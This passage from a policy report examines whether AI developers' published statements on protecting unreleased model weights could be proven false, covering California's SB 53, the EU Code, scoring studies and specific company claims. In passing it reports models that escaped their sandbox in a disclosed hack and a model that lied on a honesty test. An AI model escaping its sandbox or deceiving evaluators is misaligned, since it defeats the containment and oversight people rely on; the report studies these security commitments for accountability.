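Signatories must then adopt safeguards that meet the goal, including those in an appendix to the chapter. Much of the appendix reads like a list of control statements. A signatory should keep a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, encrypt the weights in storage and in transit with at least 256-bit encryption, require more than one proof of identity at login, restrict physical access to the machines, and run background checks on people who could reach the weights. An inspector could test most of these. For example, finding unreleased weights on a device that is not in the register would show that the register is incomplete.

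Under the EU Code, a signatory may replace a listed security measure with another that achieves the same objective, and may phase the measures in as its models become more capable. It need not protect a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. A developer can therefore follow the Code without having any particular safeguard for a particular model, so readers can't learn which safeguards it uses from a bare statement that it "follows the Code".

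### What Brussels sees and what the public sees

Within five business days of confirming a framework or an update, a signatory must give unredacted access to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the largest models. Before putting a model on the market, it must also send the office a Model Report, which covers the risks and safeguards in more detail. Every framework update needs a version number, a date and a changelog explaining what changed and why. At least once every 12 months after launching a model, the signatory must assess its framework and record any times it failed to follow it, with the reasons. That record could be used to refute a control statement, although the developer writes it.

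The public gets much less information than the AI Office. Signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only if, and only as far as, this is necessary to assess or mitigate the risks, and they may leave out anything that would weaken their security or reveal sensitive commercial information. A developer could therefore comply fully while describing access to its weights precisely to the AI Office and only vaguely to the public.

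Unlike California's law, the EU Code requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody is hurt. They must report it to the AI Office within five days, according to the law firm BCLP's summary of the timetable, and the drafters counted copying out a model's weights as a serious breach. The AI Office should therefore learn more from a year without reports than the public, which cannot see whether any were filed.

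| | SB 53 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Who must follow it | Every large frontier developer | Companies that sign |
| What they must state about weights | How they approach securing unreleased weights | A Security Goal, and a high-level description of safeguards |
| Who holds the full text | The developer, for five years | The AI Office, within five business days |
| What the public can read | The framework, with redactions | A summary, where necessary |
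| Theft that injures nobody | No report | Report to the AI Office within five days |
| Who enforces | California's attorney general | The European Commission, under the AI Act |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Enforcement so far

The first public accusation under SB 53 was made about five weeks after the law took effect, and the dispute was over wording. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports The Midas Project's allegation that the Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

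OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work on its own for long periods. It had said so in the safety report published with the model. It also conceded that it had no definitive way to measure that ability and relied on substitute tests. So, in OpenAI's reading, the promise depended on an ability it could not measure directly. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

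A company could defend an unclear security sentence in the same way, though the dispute didn't concern weights. Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, said the law requires developers to do little more than "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it".

In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, xAI published a framework that barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. Outsiders could see the conflict because xAI had committed to a specific figure on a named test. xAI answered that the threshold did not apply to a coding model. Gallagher, who recounts the episode, thinks the risk is arguably greater in models that act on their own, as coding models often do. The framework would have avoided this dispute if it had stated which models the threshold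 covered.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, first acted publicly after the Hugging Face hack. He announced a formal investigation in August 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued in mid-November. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (Scripps News, 2026) also reports an accusation of deceptive safety claims.

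The accusation, as the attorney general's office summarises it, concerns models under test, not stolen weights. It still matters to anyone who writes security statements, because a state is trying to hold a frontier developer to its public claims about safety. The duties in SB 53 add to those in other laws, so an attorney general who thinks a safety claim is deceptive can also use the state's general consumer law, which has its own remedies.

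Outsiders cannot easily tell whether companies are following SB 53 at all. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

The EU has had less time to enforce its rules. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could not demand information, inspect models or order recalls until 2 August 2026. The AI Act's confidentiality rules cover what companies send to the AI Office, so officials could question a developer about its security passage and get it changed without outsiders learning of the exchange.

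### Proposals to change SB 53

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. On 21 August 2026, a month after disclosing the Hugging Face hack, it asked California to strengthen the law. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI wants the law to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for serious incidents, meaning conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. OpenAI also wants stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development, to stop models from bypassing internal controls.

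Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that would struggle to pay for the monitoring. He added that the rules might still be necessary.

OpenAI's definition of a serious incident would not make a theft of its weights reportable, because it covers what a model does to other people's systems, and a theft compromises OpenAI's own. Lawmakers could make such thefts reportable by deleting "that results in death or bodily injury" from the part of SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident that covers weights. That deletion alone would go too far, because an engineer who opened a weights file without authorisation, even by mistake, would then have caused one. A narrower version could cover any unauthorised copy that leaves systems the developer controls.

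Even then, checking control statements would require an inspector inside the company. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill that would have required leading developers to undergo annual outside audits. When investigators depend on a company's consent, the company can limit what they examine, as happened in the Hugging Face investigation. According to Mission Local, OpenAI let the research groups METR and Redwood Research examine 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities weeks earlier. At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to look into how well its safeguards had worked.

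In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes the two California laws as creating a state-recognised system of AI auditing that includes independent verification organisations. A checkable security statement needs a named observer, and one of these organisations could fill that role if the developer shows it the access records.

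Auditors can only check what the developer has written, though. Gallagher considers the first version of Anthropic's compliance framework much thinner than its voluntary policy. She writes that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to pass. She also quotes an opposing view from Dean Ball, a policy analyst, who regards the lack of prescribed content in SB 53 as arguably a strength because the technology changes too fast for lawmakers to set good standards. That is a good reason not to write a list of safeguards into the statute, but a weaker reason to let a company leave out which safeguards it uses, since the company knows this however fast the technology changes.

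California can still decide how much detail it expects in frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, lists that level of detail among the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years. It describes SB 53 as relying on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and on government bodies to verify the companies' claims. It also recommends that California build its capacity for outside assessment and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

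Officials can verify a claim only if it is detailed enough that a check could show it to be false. This requires less than full disclosure. For example, a developer that states a limit of 50 people gives officials a number to check without naming those people or describing the system that stores their names.

New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frameworks, transparency and incident reports, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. A developer that writes one framework for all three states will have to include as much detail as the most demanding state requires.

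## How specific is the security wording, by the measurements made so far?

Researchers have tried to measure how much developers disclose by comparing their public documents with lists of criteria. Two teams gave numerical scores, and a campaign group compiled a descriptive table. None of them tried to find which statements could be shown false, but their criteria and examples help answer that question.

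### What companies had published about weights by the end of 2024

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies had joined by July 2024. One of the commitments was to protect "proprietary and unreleased" model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for public evidence that the 16 companies had kept their commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 indicators, using the White House's own words, and scored each company one or zero on each indicator. They accepted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024.

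Companies scored lowest on weight security, with an average of 22.9%. The average across all 30 indicators was 53.3%. Three indicators covered weights:

| Indicator | What earned the point | Who earned it |
|---|---|---|
| Secure environment for weights | Controls that protect the weights specifically, beyond general cloud security | Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Insider threat detection | A programme that covers the company's models or AI services | Anthropic |
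| Limited access to weights | Access only for staff whose role requires it; limits on data or code did not count | Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |

The table shows eight points out of a possible 48, or 16.7%, which matches the 17% in the study's abstract. The 22.9% figure adds three points that the researchers gave Palantir, a data analysis company, by default because they did not consider it a frontier developer. The lower figure is the better measure of disclosure.

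The researchers withheld points because the disclosures were narrow. Cohere, a Canadian developer, cited a SOC 2 report but gave no details about protecting model weights. Meta wrote that it intended to detect insider threats but gave no evidence that it had started. IBM and Nvidia sell security services to customers but did not clearly disclose that they use the same protections for their own models.

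The scoring was not entirely consistent. Cohere wrote that only employees who needed access for their role could reach its "cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools", and got no point because the statement was not about weights. Google got the point for a general policy of giving access only to necessary personnel, and Microsoft got it for controls on access to its "AI technology", but the published reasons for those two points don't mention weights either. Without those two points, the average would fall to 12.5%.

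Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, then discussed their disagreements with the rest of the team. Before that discussion, they agreed on 75.6% of the pairs, which Wang and colleagues call substantial agreement. But companies earned about half of all the points, so two people awarding points at random at that rate would agree about half the time. The researchers' agreement was therefore roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

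Some of the zeros also mean less than they seem to. Wang and colleagues judged each company on its flagship model, which for Meta was Llama 3.3 and for Stability AI was Stable Diffusion 3.5. Both companies had published those models' weights, so there were no secret weights to protect. Wang and colleagues also criticise the White House for seeking weight protection from companies that mostly don't develop models.

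### Goals, safeguards and proof

The White House study drew on blog posts and technical reports, among other sources. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored only frameworks, reasoning that these are formal commitments to continuing practice, while a technical report may describe something a company did once. The researchers work at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. They scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

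Each criterion gets a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. One researcher first scored three of the assessment's four parts, and another scored the fourth, on governance. Two more researchers then reviewed every score. Because the reviewers started from existing scores, this process does not show how often independent scorers would agree.

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues describe their benchmark as aspirational, so a low total partly reflects how new the field is.

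Five of the 65 criteria deal directly with protecting weights. Two cover whether the developer sets a goal for how secure the weights must be at each level of dangerous ability, one in words and the other in numbers. The other three cover whether the developer defines its safeguards precisely, offers proof that they are sufficient, and has outsiders verify this. The table gives the scores for all but the goals in numbers, on which ten developers scored zero. Its last column uses Zhu's catalogue to show whether the developer had issued a newer text by about September 2026.

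| Developer | Goals in words | Safeguards defined | Proof they suffice | Outside verification | Newer text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 50% | 90% | 50% | 0% | None |
| Microsoft | 50% | 75% | 10% | 10% | February 2026 |
| Anthropic | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% | July 2026 |
| OpenAI | 10% | 50% | 25% | 25% | None |
| G42 | 90% | 50% | 10% | 10% | None |
| NVIDIA | 25% | 50% | 0% | 0% | None |
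| Google DeepMind | 75% | 25% | 25% | 0% | April 2026 |
| Cohere | 25% | 25% | 10% | 10% | None |
| Meta | 75% | 10% | 10% | 0% | April 2026 |
| Magic | 50% | 10% | 0% | 0% | None |
| xAI | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% | June 2026 |
| Naver | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | July 2026 |
| Median | 50% | 37.5% | 10% | 0% | |

Developers described their security goals, and to a lesser extent the measures they would take, much more fully than they explained why those measures would work or who would check them. Amazon, the clearest example, described its security arrangements in nearly three pages, naming an encryption standard (AES-256 GCM) and a certified system for managing keys. It also reported using mathematical proof (formal methods) to verify some of its safeguards. But it scored zero for outside verification that its safeguards were sufficient.

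Few companies did well on both goals and safeguards. Google DeepMind and Meta each scored 75% for their goals, but 25% and 10% respectively for defining safeguards. OpenAI described in detail the security it required for models at its High capability threshold, but did not state what level of protection would be enough. These differences match the distinction between outcome and control statements, so a single security score would not show which kind a developer had written.

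Only Google DeepMind (50%) and Anthropic (10%) scored above zero for stating goals in numbers. Google DeepMind earned its score by tying RAND security levels to its capability thresholds. The 3 in "SL3" stands for a kind of attacker, so it is not a measurement in the way that "50 people" is.

A table compiled in late 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, helps explain Google DeepMind's low score for safeguards. It sets passages from developers' frameworks beside the commitments in the EU Code, with comments but no scores. Google DeepMind had named the RAND levels without listing the measures that would reach them, because it expected the measures to "evolve substantially". According to the table, Anthropic clearly defined which attackers its safeguards for ASL-3, one of its AI Safety Levels, should and should not stop, but it described the measures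 themselves as high-level outcomes without "actionable and measurable protocols". Stelling and colleagues likewise found that Anthropic gave details for the lower ASL-2 level and mostly outcomes for ASL-3, so its wording was less specific at the higher-risk level.

Stelling and colleagues treated the security controls in OpenAI's framework as requirements described in detail, while the Future of Life Institute, reading the same framework, called them "only illustrative examples". If a company commits to every control it lists, an auditor can refute its statement by finding one missing, but if the controls are only examples, the company can drop any of them, however technically detailed they are.

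Stelling and colleagues conclude that developers specify security more precisely than misuse safeguards such as filters. This conclusion rests on the best scores, which were 74% for security and 40% for misuse. Both scores cover the definition of safeguards and the proof that they suffice. Amazon and Microsoft account for most of the gap between the best scores. The medians are much closer, at about 28% for security and 25% for misuse.

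### What the scores reward

A score measures how well a text matches the criteria, so a company can earn a high score with a statement that nobody could show to be false. The highest score for goals, 90%, went to G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. Its framework says it should be "highly unlikely" that a malicious person or organisation, including a state, could obtain the weights. A theft would not refute this, because unlikely things happen and the statement gives no probability. The statement is also an aim, which G42 could hold even if it had done nothing to protect the model. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework.

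Meta's 75% is based partly on a promise that, for its most dangerous category of model, "Access is strictly limited to a small number of experts". The promise includes no figure, so Meta can decide afterwards how many people count as "a small number".

The White House indicators have a similar weakness. A company could earn the point for limited access by stating that only staff who need the weights for their job can reach them. The company decides who needs them, so the statement could be true even if 1,000 people had access. A company that said only 50 people may copy the weights, which an auditor could check, might not earn the point, because it didn't say whether those 50 people needed that permission.

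A framework that contained only the sentence about 50 people would also score badly under SaferAI's criteria. To do well, a developer must describe safeguards for every level of capability it has defined, and one limit on access covers very little. This is reasonable for judging whether a company has a complete plan, but a reader can't infer from Amazon's 90% that its three pages contain more checkable statements than a shorter framework. To find out, someone would have to go through the sentences one by one.

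The scores are still some guide to checkability, because SaferAI's researchers gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". The criterion on outside verification also requires something close to a named observer, and nobody scored above 25% on it. That is probably the study's most useful number for anyone who wants to check security statements.

### Silence and practice

Both scoring teams warn that a company may protect its weights better than its documents suggest. The White House commitments did not require companies to publish anything about weight security, and Wang and colleagues accept that some may have withheld information for security reasons. They add that disclosing everything about how a company protects its weights could weaken that protection, though at least one company met each of the three indicators. Stelling and colleagues note that a company with strong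 internal practices could score lower than one with weaker practices and clearer documents.

Errors in the other direction are also possible, since a company can write a detailed commitment and ignore it. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without the accompanying safety document, despite a commitment in its framework to share evaluation results. They also suggest that companies with less capable models may find it easier to publish ambitious promises, because they face less pressure to carry them out.

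A score of zero is therefore evidence about what a company has told the public, and only weak evidence about its security. Companies can also get the same zero for different kinds of text. SaferAI gave zero for defining safeguards to both Naver, which described none, and xAI, which wrote that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". An outsider learns about the same amount from each, but xAI has made a claim about itself, and a regulator could ask which standards it meant.

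Summaries can omit security commitments that the frameworks contain. In the Future of Life Institute's table, the entries for Meta and xAI list measures such as filters and safety training, but no protections against theft. Both companies' frameworks did address theft, though only in the brief phrases that Stelling and colleagues quote. The institute also reports finding no public framework from three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

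### How much of this is out of date

Companies have since replaced half of the twelve frameworks that SaferAI scored, including those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which are among the companies with the most capable models. Four of the five frameworks in the Future of Life Institute's table have also been replaced. The exception is OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI is rewriting. The White House study is older still. Anthropic's point for insider threat detection, the only one that any company earned through disclosure, came from a version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that it has since replaced.

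The scores for the other frameworks, including Amazon's and G42's, which scored highest on security, still describe the current texts. The revised frameworks may be better or worse than the versions that were scored, though Stelling and colleagues found that xAI and Google DeepMind weakened some commitments when they revised theirs in 2025.

SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. When Anthropic published a separate compliance framework that December, the researchers kept to the older document because they considered it more comprehensive. None of the three exercises has scored that framework or OpenAI's equivalent, although the two companies now use these documents to describe their security to regulators.

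## Which statements about controls and certificates could be shown false?

Section 3 of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's security for regulators in two of the document's twenty pages. It describes the security programme in general terms, then lists safeguards in a table under four headings: protection of unreleased model weights, hardening of interface access to them, insider threats, and security assurance. The Future of Life Institute gives the same four headings for the EU Code, so OpenAI evidently arranged its table to match. The document is also OpenAI's framework under SB 53, so a false entry could cause trouble for the company in California as well as in the EU.

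Nearly every entry is undated and in the present tense, so "Model weights are protected through encryption" might describe only the day OpenAI published it, 28 May 2026. Zhu, who traced 710 commitments through successive versions of the frameworks, reads such sentences as the strongest kind of commitment, because policy documents normally state standing rules in the present tense. SB 53 supports this reading, since it requires developers to comply with their frameworks as well as publish them. On this reading, finding an unencrypted copy six months later would refute the statement, unless OpenAI had changed the text in the meantime.

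OpenAI calls the table a "non-exhaustive list", which does not weaken the entries. Under a drafting rule that Zhu adopts, a list after "including" may be incomplete but commits the writer to every item on it, while items after "for example" are only illustrations. Three of OpenAI's best-known safeguards are illustrations, because the company writes that it uses "access controls (e.g., multi-factor authentication, multi-party approval, and detailed logging)". If OpenAI dropped one of the three, it could argue that the sentence was still true.

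### Encryption

OpenAI claims to encrypt unreleased model weights both "at rest" (in storage) and "in transit" (moving across a network). One readable copy on a company disk or one unencrypted transfer between data centres would refute this claim. An engineer who works on the storage systems could come across such a copy, and an auditor could scan for one, but neither would normally tell the public. OpenAI promises to assess its framework at least every 12 months. If it finds that it has broken a commitment under the EU Code, it will draw up a remediation plan and update the framework "as appropriate", but it does not promise to announce the lapse.

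xAI (2026) lists "encryption of model weights" among its safeguards without saying in which state. If xAI encrypted the weights on their way to a data centre and stored them there unencrypted, its statement would still be true. Amazon is more precise than either company, because AES-256 GCM, the encryption method it names, uses a 256-bit key and also reveals whether anyone has altered the file. An auditor who found Amazon's weights stored under a weaker method could show that claim to be false. OpenAI gives no key length, although the EU Code's appendix asks for at least 256 bits, so weights under an obsolete method would still count as encrypted.

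A developer also has weights other than those of the finished model. During training it regularly saves checkpoints, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on outside audits of AI developers, defines as saved snapshots of a model's parameters. A late checkpoint may be nearly as valuable to a thief as the final version. OpenAI's heading, "Protection of unreleased model weights", suggests that the encryption claim covers checkpoints. But OpenAI writes elsewhere in the document that its risk processes apply to models it has "deployed externally, and in some cases internally". It could therefore argue that the framework doesn't cover a model still in training.

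The largest gap concerns weights in use. To answer a customer's question, a chip must hold the weights in its memory, ordinarily decrypted. A popular model runs on many machines around the clock, so readable copies exist all the time, usually with each chip holding part of the model. An intruder who controls those machines can copy the weights from memory without touching an encrypted file, and OpenAI's statement about encryption would still be true. Some newer chips can keep data encrypted in memory and decrypt it only inside the processor, a technique called confidential computing. OpenAI does not mention this technique in the framework or say who holds the keys to the encrypted copies.

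### Approval by more than one person

Suppose that OpenAI does require multi-party approval, even though the wording doesn't guarantee it. An auditor could draw 50 entries from the access log and look for two names on each. But the auditor would first need to know which actions require two approvals, and OpenAI doesn't say. The rule might cover:

- reading the weights
- copying them to another server inside the company
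- sending them to an outside host
- giving a new employee permission to do any of these

If OpenAI's rule requiring a second approval covers only copies that leave the company, one engineer acting alone could move the weights to a poorly guarded internal server without breaking it. OpenAI also doesn't say who may give that approval. A teammate who approves every request within seconds would satisfy the rule, and an automated check might too.

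In a May 2025 report on its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic named four security measures: two-party authorization, control over the software on staff computers, procedures for managing changes to its systems, and limits on outgoing bandwidth. The report leaves a similar gap, because a reader would need the list of actions covered by two-party authorization to test that measure.

A bandwidth limit is easier to test, because the tester only has to try sending data faster than the limit allows. It slows theft because the weights are large. If a company capped outgoing traffic at 10 megabytes a second, a thief would need about 2.3 days to send out a 2-terabyte file, which gives the security team time to notice. At 1 gigabyte a second, the theft would take 33 minutes. A company with either cap could truthfully write that it limits bandwidth, so the size of the cap matters more than its existence.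 OpenAI's statement that it limits the rate of access to model parameters through its interfaces has the same weakness, since any limit would make it true.

### Sandboxes and staff

OpenAI also writes that "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default." A sandbox is a closed-off computing environment, and egress is the traffic that leaves it. An auditor could refute the statement by finding a model that runs outside any sandbox, or by creating a new sandbox and finding that it starts with open internet access. But "by default" allows exceptions, so if the auditor found 200 existing sandboxes with open connections, OpenAI could reply that someone had approved each one.

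About two months after publishing this statement, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, in which its models escaped their test environment. The control statement could still have been true that day, because if the environment was as OpenAI described it, the models were running in a sandbox when they escaped. The escape would refute the outcome statement that OpenAI's models cannot leave their sandboxes, but OpenAI did not make that claim here.

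The entry on staff is among the easiest to refute. OpenAI writes that it screens its personnel, "employees and contractors", which seems to mean all of them. One unscreened contractor would make the statement false. That contractor would probably know, and an auditor could find out from personnel files. OpenAI doesn't say what the screening involves, so a single phone call to a former employer might count. The statement also leaves out people who work for someone else, such as the staff of a company that hosts OpenAI's servers. Mistral blamed its 2024 leak on a customer's employee, whom a rule about Mistral's own staff and contractors wouldn't have covered.

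The table includes OpenAI's statement that it maintains "27/7/365 incident response capabilities", which is false if taken literally but is presumably a slip for 24/7/365. Outsiders can also partly test the intended claim, because OpenAI invites researchers to report vulnerabilities. If a researcher reported a live break-in at three in the morning on a public holiday and got no response until the next working day, that would be good evidence against the claim.

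### Based on, reviewed, and up to a baseline

xAI writes that it has implemented information security standards "adopted based on the NIST 800-171 Rev.3 framework". An assessor can check each requirement on that list, but xAI doesn't claim to meet them. A company could read the list, adopt a third of it and truthfully describe the result as based on NIST 800-171. To refute the statement, someone would have to show that the document played no part in xAI's choices, which even an insider would struggle to do. A reader could easily mistake it for an attestation statement because it names an official standard, but no outside body has attested to anything.

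Two other statements in xAI's security section are more definite. The company says that it will keep a documented Security Goal and review it at least once a year. An employee, or an official with the power to demand the document, could check whether it exists and when it was last reviewed. The public could not, because xAI doesn't promise to publish it. xAI also lists real-time monitoring "to prevent unauthorized transfer", which states both a control and its purpose. If the monitors recorded a theft and nobody stopped it, that would show that the control existed but didn't achieve its purpose.

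xAI adds that it has measures against "large-scale extraction and distillation of reasoning traces". In distillation, an outsider collects a model's answers in bulk and trains another model to imitate them, so the outsider gets much of the ability without stealing the weights. xAI doesn't name any of the measures, so an auditor would have nothing specific to look for.

Zhu quotes a sentence from section 3 of Anthropic's current Frontier Compliance Framework: "Security controls are regularly tested and independently reviewed to ensure effectiveness." Anthropic gives no interval in this sentence, so a two-year gap between tests would not clearly refute it. Anthropic also doesn't name the reviewer here. An accounting firm would count as independent, and arguably so would an Anthropic team that does not report to the head of security.

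Reviews also differ greatly in depth. Financial auditors distinguish "limited" assurance from "reasonable" assurance, which expresses more confidence in the conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* equates reasonable assurance with the second level of its scale for AI audits and describes two more demanding levels. A developer could write "independently reviewed" after even the shallowest review.

Anthropic's earlier wording was more specific. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it expected audits to test whether a sample of the defined controls worked, and expert red-teamers recognized in competitions to carry out broad, independent tests. An auditor could have asked to see the sample and the testers' names. Under the present wording, an insider could refute the claim about review only by showing that nobody independent had reviewed the controls, or perhaps that some controls had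 never been reviewed. Anthropic's certificates are evidence that outside reviews have taken place, so the claim is probably true, but a reader learns little from it about how secure the weights are.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* gives less detail on its controls. Meta says it has processes to ensure that weight security meets "a baseline of controls" for models it releases under the framework, but it doesn't list the controls. Someone with the list could find a model that fell short of it, though Meta could answer that it had the processes and they failed. Meta writes only that strong weight security is "important" for a model still in development if the model may enable a catastrophic outcome. That is an opinion about security, not a claim about what Meta does.

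Meta says it is developing a confidential channel through which employees could report a missing control. The reports would go to Meta's internal governance function and to its Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk, who are also responsible for applying the framework. Meta doesn't commit to publishing the reports.

Meta makes one security promise that the public can check. It says it will publish a preparedness report for each frontier model release, and that the report will include an overview of its approach to weight security. A single vague paragraph would keep the promise, but a report with no overview would break it.

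### What the certificates cover

OpenAI lists "ISO 27001 certification" among the ways it validates its controls, and it has posted the certificate publicly, so anyone could find out if it had expired. But according to OpenAI's trust portal, the certificate documents a management system for only three services: the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu.

OpenAI can't run those services without copies of the models, so the scope plausibly includes machines that hold weights. But the scope doesn't list the clusters where OpenAI trains new models or the storage where its researchers keep checkpoints. One would expect to find the weights of a model that is not yet on sale in those places. If "unreleased" means "not yet on sale", the promise in OpenAI's framework covers the weights of models that none of the three certified services offers. If it means "unpublished", some copies of the weights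 are probably inside the scope and others outside it.

SOC 2 has a similar limit, because the public can check that an audit took place but cannot see which individual controls the auditor tested or which ones failed. StackPosture, a website that tracks software vendors' certifications, reported in June 2026 that OpenAI's SOC 2 Type II report covered the API platform and the Enterprise, Edu and Team versions of ChatGPT. Readers have to sign a confidentiality agreement to see the report. OpenAI also publishes a SOC 3 report, a short version for general readers that leaves out the auditor's detailed tests.

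OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), dated 28 July, lists eight business products and programmes against three audit programmes. OpenAI counts a product as in scope for a programme if the controls that auditors assess under that programme cover it. This is a sensible way to inform a customer who wants to know whether a subscription is safe for confidential files, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know about the weights of next year's model, which is not yet a product.

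OpenAI also writes that its security programme is "aligned with" ISO 27001 and three related standards. ISO 27017 covers cloud services, ISO 27018 covers personal data in public clouds, and ISO 27701 covers privacy management. All three are mainly about protecting customers and their data. "Aligned with" is weaker than "certified", because a company can judge its own alignment.

Anthropic's public description has a similar focus. On a help page about commercial products such as Claude for Work and its API, Anthropic lists ISO 27001 and both types of SOC 2 report as evidence of its commitment to the security of users' information. In its list of voluntary commitments, Anthropic says that it has safeguards tailored to AI model development and that independent assessors periodically evaluate its security controls. A reader would have to request the reports through Anthropic's portal and check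 the scope of each to learn whether those assessors examined the safeguards around weights.

xAI writes that its standards are "supported by SOC 2 Type II evaluations" but doesn't give the auditor, the period or the systems covered. A customer who asked for the report could discover that there wasn't one. An evaluation of a single customer service would be enough to make the statement true.

None of these descriptions mentions the training clusters or the stores of unreleased weights. The assessors may have examined them anyway, and a company can apply the same controls to systems outside its certificate's scope.

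Certification bodies warn against reading too much into their certificates. EY CertifyPoint, which certified Google Cloud under ISO 27017, wrote on the certificate that it "is not meant to express any form of assurance on the performance" of the organisation. It explained that assessors examine only a sample.

### The statements side by side

The table gives the most definite statements from the five companies. "Insider" means an employee or contractor with access to the relevant system, and "auditor" includes a regulator who can demand records.

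| Developer and statement | Kind | What would refute it | Who could see that |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: weights encrypted at rest and in transit | Control | One readable stored copy, or one unencrypted transfer | Insider or auditor |
| OpenAI: access controls, "e.g." multi-party approval | Control | The absence of any access controls; one missing example is not enough | Insider or auditor |
| OpenAI: models run in sandboxes with restricted egress by default | Control | A model running outside a sandbox, or a new sandbox with open internet access | Insider or auditor |
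| OpenAI: employees and contractors screened | Control | One unscreened person | That person, other insiders or an auditor |
| OpenAI: ISO 27001 certification | Attestation | No valid certificate | Anyone |
| OpenAI: SOC 2 Type II audits | Attestation | No such report | Customers who ask for it |
| xAI: standards "adopted based on" NIST 800-171 | Control | Proof that xAI made no use of the document | Hardly anyone |
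| xAI: encryption of model weights | Control | No encrypted weights anywhere | Insider or auditor |
| xAI: a documented Security Goal, reviewed yearly | Control | No document, or a year without a review | Insider or auditor |
| xAI: SOC 2 Type II evaluations | Attestation | No such report | Customers who ask for it |
| Anthropic: controls "regularly tested and independently reviewed" | Control and attestation | No tests, or no independent review | Insider or auditor |
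| Amazon: AES-256 GCM encryption | Control | Weights stored under a weaker method | Insider or auditor |
| Meta: weight security meets "a baseline of controls" | Control | A released model that misses part of the baseline | Insider or auditor who has the baseline |
| Meta: each preparedness report has an overview of weight security | Control (a promise to publish) | A report without one | Anyone |

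Most of the statements can be shown false, which is better than the low scores for these companies' documents might suggest. But the public can directly check only two of the fourteen, and checking those two would not reveal a missing safeguard. The public would learn that a copy of the weights was unencrypted only if an insider spoke out, a regulator published its findings, or a thief released the copy.

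### If every statement were true

If OpenAI does everything listed in its table, someone who pulls a disk out of a server gets an unreadable file, and screening may keep a person with an obviously worrying record out of jobs near the weights. But someone who breaks into a machine running the model can still copy the weights from memory, and perhaps so can a screened engineer who maintains that machine. A reader who knows that the table is accurate therefore knows which thefts have become harder, but not whether an easier one remains.

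The risk of theft depends heavily on how many routes to the weights remain open. If a thief has ten independent routes, each with a 10% chance of success in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the developer's controls closed five routes completely, the chance would fall to 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If there were twenty routes to begin with, closing five would leave it at 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79%. The developer could publish the same true list of five perfect controls in both cases. Real attackers also look for the weakest route, so closing the five hardest ones might make almost no difference.

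Comparing OpenAI's table with RAND's benchmark for a given security level doesn't reveal which routes are open. OpenAI says that its list is not exhaustive, so a missing entry isn't evidence of a missing control. For example, OpenAI may use confidential computing without listing it.

A false entry would tell the reader more than a true one. If an auditor found readable weights on a disk after OpenAI had written that it encrypts them, the reader would learn of one unprotected route to the weights and would have reason to doubt the rest of the list, because the company had been wrong about its own systems.

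## Can a claim to withstand a given kind of attacker be shown false?

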